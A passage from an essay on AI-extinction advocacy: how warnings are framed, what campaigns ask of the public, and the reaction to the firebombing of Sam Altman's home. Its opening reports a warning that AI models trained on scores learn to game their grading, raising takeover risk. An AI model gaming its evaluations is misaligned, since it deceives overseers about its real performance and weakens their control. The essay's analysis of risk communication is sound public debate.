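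Other experts give a timeframe but no probability. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The warning is based on the concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Researchers can already look for this behaviour, so at least part of the reasoning can be tested before the three years are over.

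His conclusion is harder to test because "high" could mean 20 percent or 80. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, a listener who took it to mean 80 percent should lose much more confidence in him than one who took it to mean 20, as in the earlier Bayesian example. Stating a number avoids this ambiguity.

### What campaigns ask people to do

Fear-appeal research suggests that a warning works better when it tells people how to reduce the danger and gives them reason to think the remedy will work. AI campaigns usually do the first. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Elmore of PauseAI US was preparing a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also mentions petitions and public education. One of ControlAI's sponsored videos is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI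 From Killing You".

That title promises an easy remedy, but many viewers will doubt a remedy so small compared with the danger. A campaign can answer that doubt only by explaining the steps by which the viewer's action would lower the risk. The table lists possible steps.

| Request | How it could lower the risk | What people may still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Contact a legislator | Politicians give AI more attention and pass a law | Whether one letter matters, and what law to ask for |
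| Back a pause | Researchers get more time to learn how to control advanced AI | Whether other countries would pause too |
| Support a treaty on AI chips | Nobody can gather enough hardware to build superintelligence | Whether governments would agree, and could catch cheats |
| Support safety standards | Companies have to find and report dangers earlier | Whether a report would stop a company from going ahead |

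Soares recounts that when an interviewer asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it were getting out of control, Vance wondered whether China would stop too. A campaign that asks for a pause without mentioning China leaves that question unanswered. Lifland and colleagues address it by proposing an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They add that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, so racing ahead might not keep the technology from China.

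Yudkowsky gives the most complete explanation in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that closing one company or one country's data centres would not change the overall direction, because others would continue, and that only a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware that trains and runs advanced AI would work. Most readers will never negotiate a treaty, so campaigners who agree with him need to explain how letters and protests could lead to one.

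His own message used to give people much less to work towards. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus quotes him as writing that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem "or even try very hard". By the time the book came out, The Decoder quoted him as saying that every company building such AI "should be shut down", which is an extreme demand but one people can work towards.

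Safety standards are the easiest of these requests to grant, but they fit the warning least well, which was Soares's complaint about SB 1047. Advocates of modest standards could reply that a reporting law is a first step, and that it helps regulators learn of dangers earlier and act sooner. This reply would also ease the suspicion Soares describes, provided the advocates say openly what they think the later steps are.

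### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old suspect at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal officials alleged that he was carrying a document that discussed both killing Altman and humanity's "impending extinction" by AI.

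Several people blamed the warnings for the attack. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that doomers needed to look at "what they have helped incite". Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, said doomers had a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" and that spreading such ideas has consequences. According to NonZero Newsletter, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt read some of the suspect's online posts and concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had gradually radicalised him. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), published in Fortune, called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in its headline.

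Extinction warnings plausibly influenced him, because he seems to have written about extinction himself. That doesn't show that he would have been peaceful without them, or that they are false, since a true warning could also lead someone to violence. The people making the charge have interests too, since OpenAI helps fund political groups that campaign against the "doomers". Lehane's description is also inaccurate, because people who fear extinction from AI are generally pessimistic about the technology, not about human nature.

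Lehane's criticism was broader than most of these accounts suggest. Angelo reports that Lehane also mocked optimists who promise everyone a beachside home and a life of painting watercolours, and admitted that his own industry had explained itself badly. But some X users pointed out to Krishnan that AI executives, including Altman, had also warned of mass destruction. If extreme warnings encourage violence, companies that issue them share the responsibility.

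Advocates immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI said that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over about two years, but had no role in the organisation and had attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. Fortune quotes a December 2025 post linked to him as saying, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

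PauseAI also argues that frightened people need something lawful to do, and that without peaceful movements some of them would act alone. This is a sensible claim about efficacy, like those in the fear-appeal research. The suspect's case fits it poorly, because he had found a peaceful movement two years earlier. But nobody can count the people such movements have steered away from violence.

Yudkowsky's reply gives a frightened person a practical reason for restraint. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) distinguishes the force behind any law from violence by individuals. He argues that attacking one company or researcher would not prevent extinction, because the others would carry on. A reader who believes everyone is about to die might ignore an appeal to good manners, but should care whether an attack would help.

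Agustín Covarrubias, whose non-profit encourages people to work on AI risk, thinks it would be wrong to blame AI safety advocates for the attack. He also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people can misread arguments with such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be a continuing effort. That is a fair standard for anyone who warns of extinction, because they can foresee that a few listeners will be desperate, and explaining why violence would fail takes little effort.

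People also make threats over AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. Days before the attack, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and the councillor found a note reading "No data centers". Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. Campaigners who talked about electricity bills instead of extinction would not necessarily avoid contributing to such threats.

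### Sounding alarmist or warning too late

How much credibility advocates should risk depends partly on how soon the danger might arrive. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues have projected, advocates have little time to use any credibility they save by speaking cautiously. Legislators need months or years to write a law, and a treaty would take longer. If superhuman AI is decades away, the public will still need advocates it trusts in 2040, and it may no longer trust a movement that staked its reputation on 2027.

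Since nobody knows which is true, campaigners have good reason to be blunt about the danger but cautious about the date. Someone who says "I think there's a one in ten chance that this kills us" loses little credibility if nothing happens, and under the warning threshold worked out earlier, a chance that high can justify speaking even if people trust the speaker somewhat less afterward. But campaigners who say "we have until 2027" will find it harder to argue for action in 2028, when the danger could be greater.

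The harm from a mild warning is easier to overlook than the harm from an alarmist one, because a politician who hears a mild warning and does nothing rarely explains why. If the danger is real, the mistake of understating it might be impossible to correct, whereas a campaigner who sounds alarmist can sometimes recover with better evidence. That doesn't justify exaggeration, but the guests at Soares's dinner said less than they believed, apparently to protect their standing with an official who was already more worried than they sounded.
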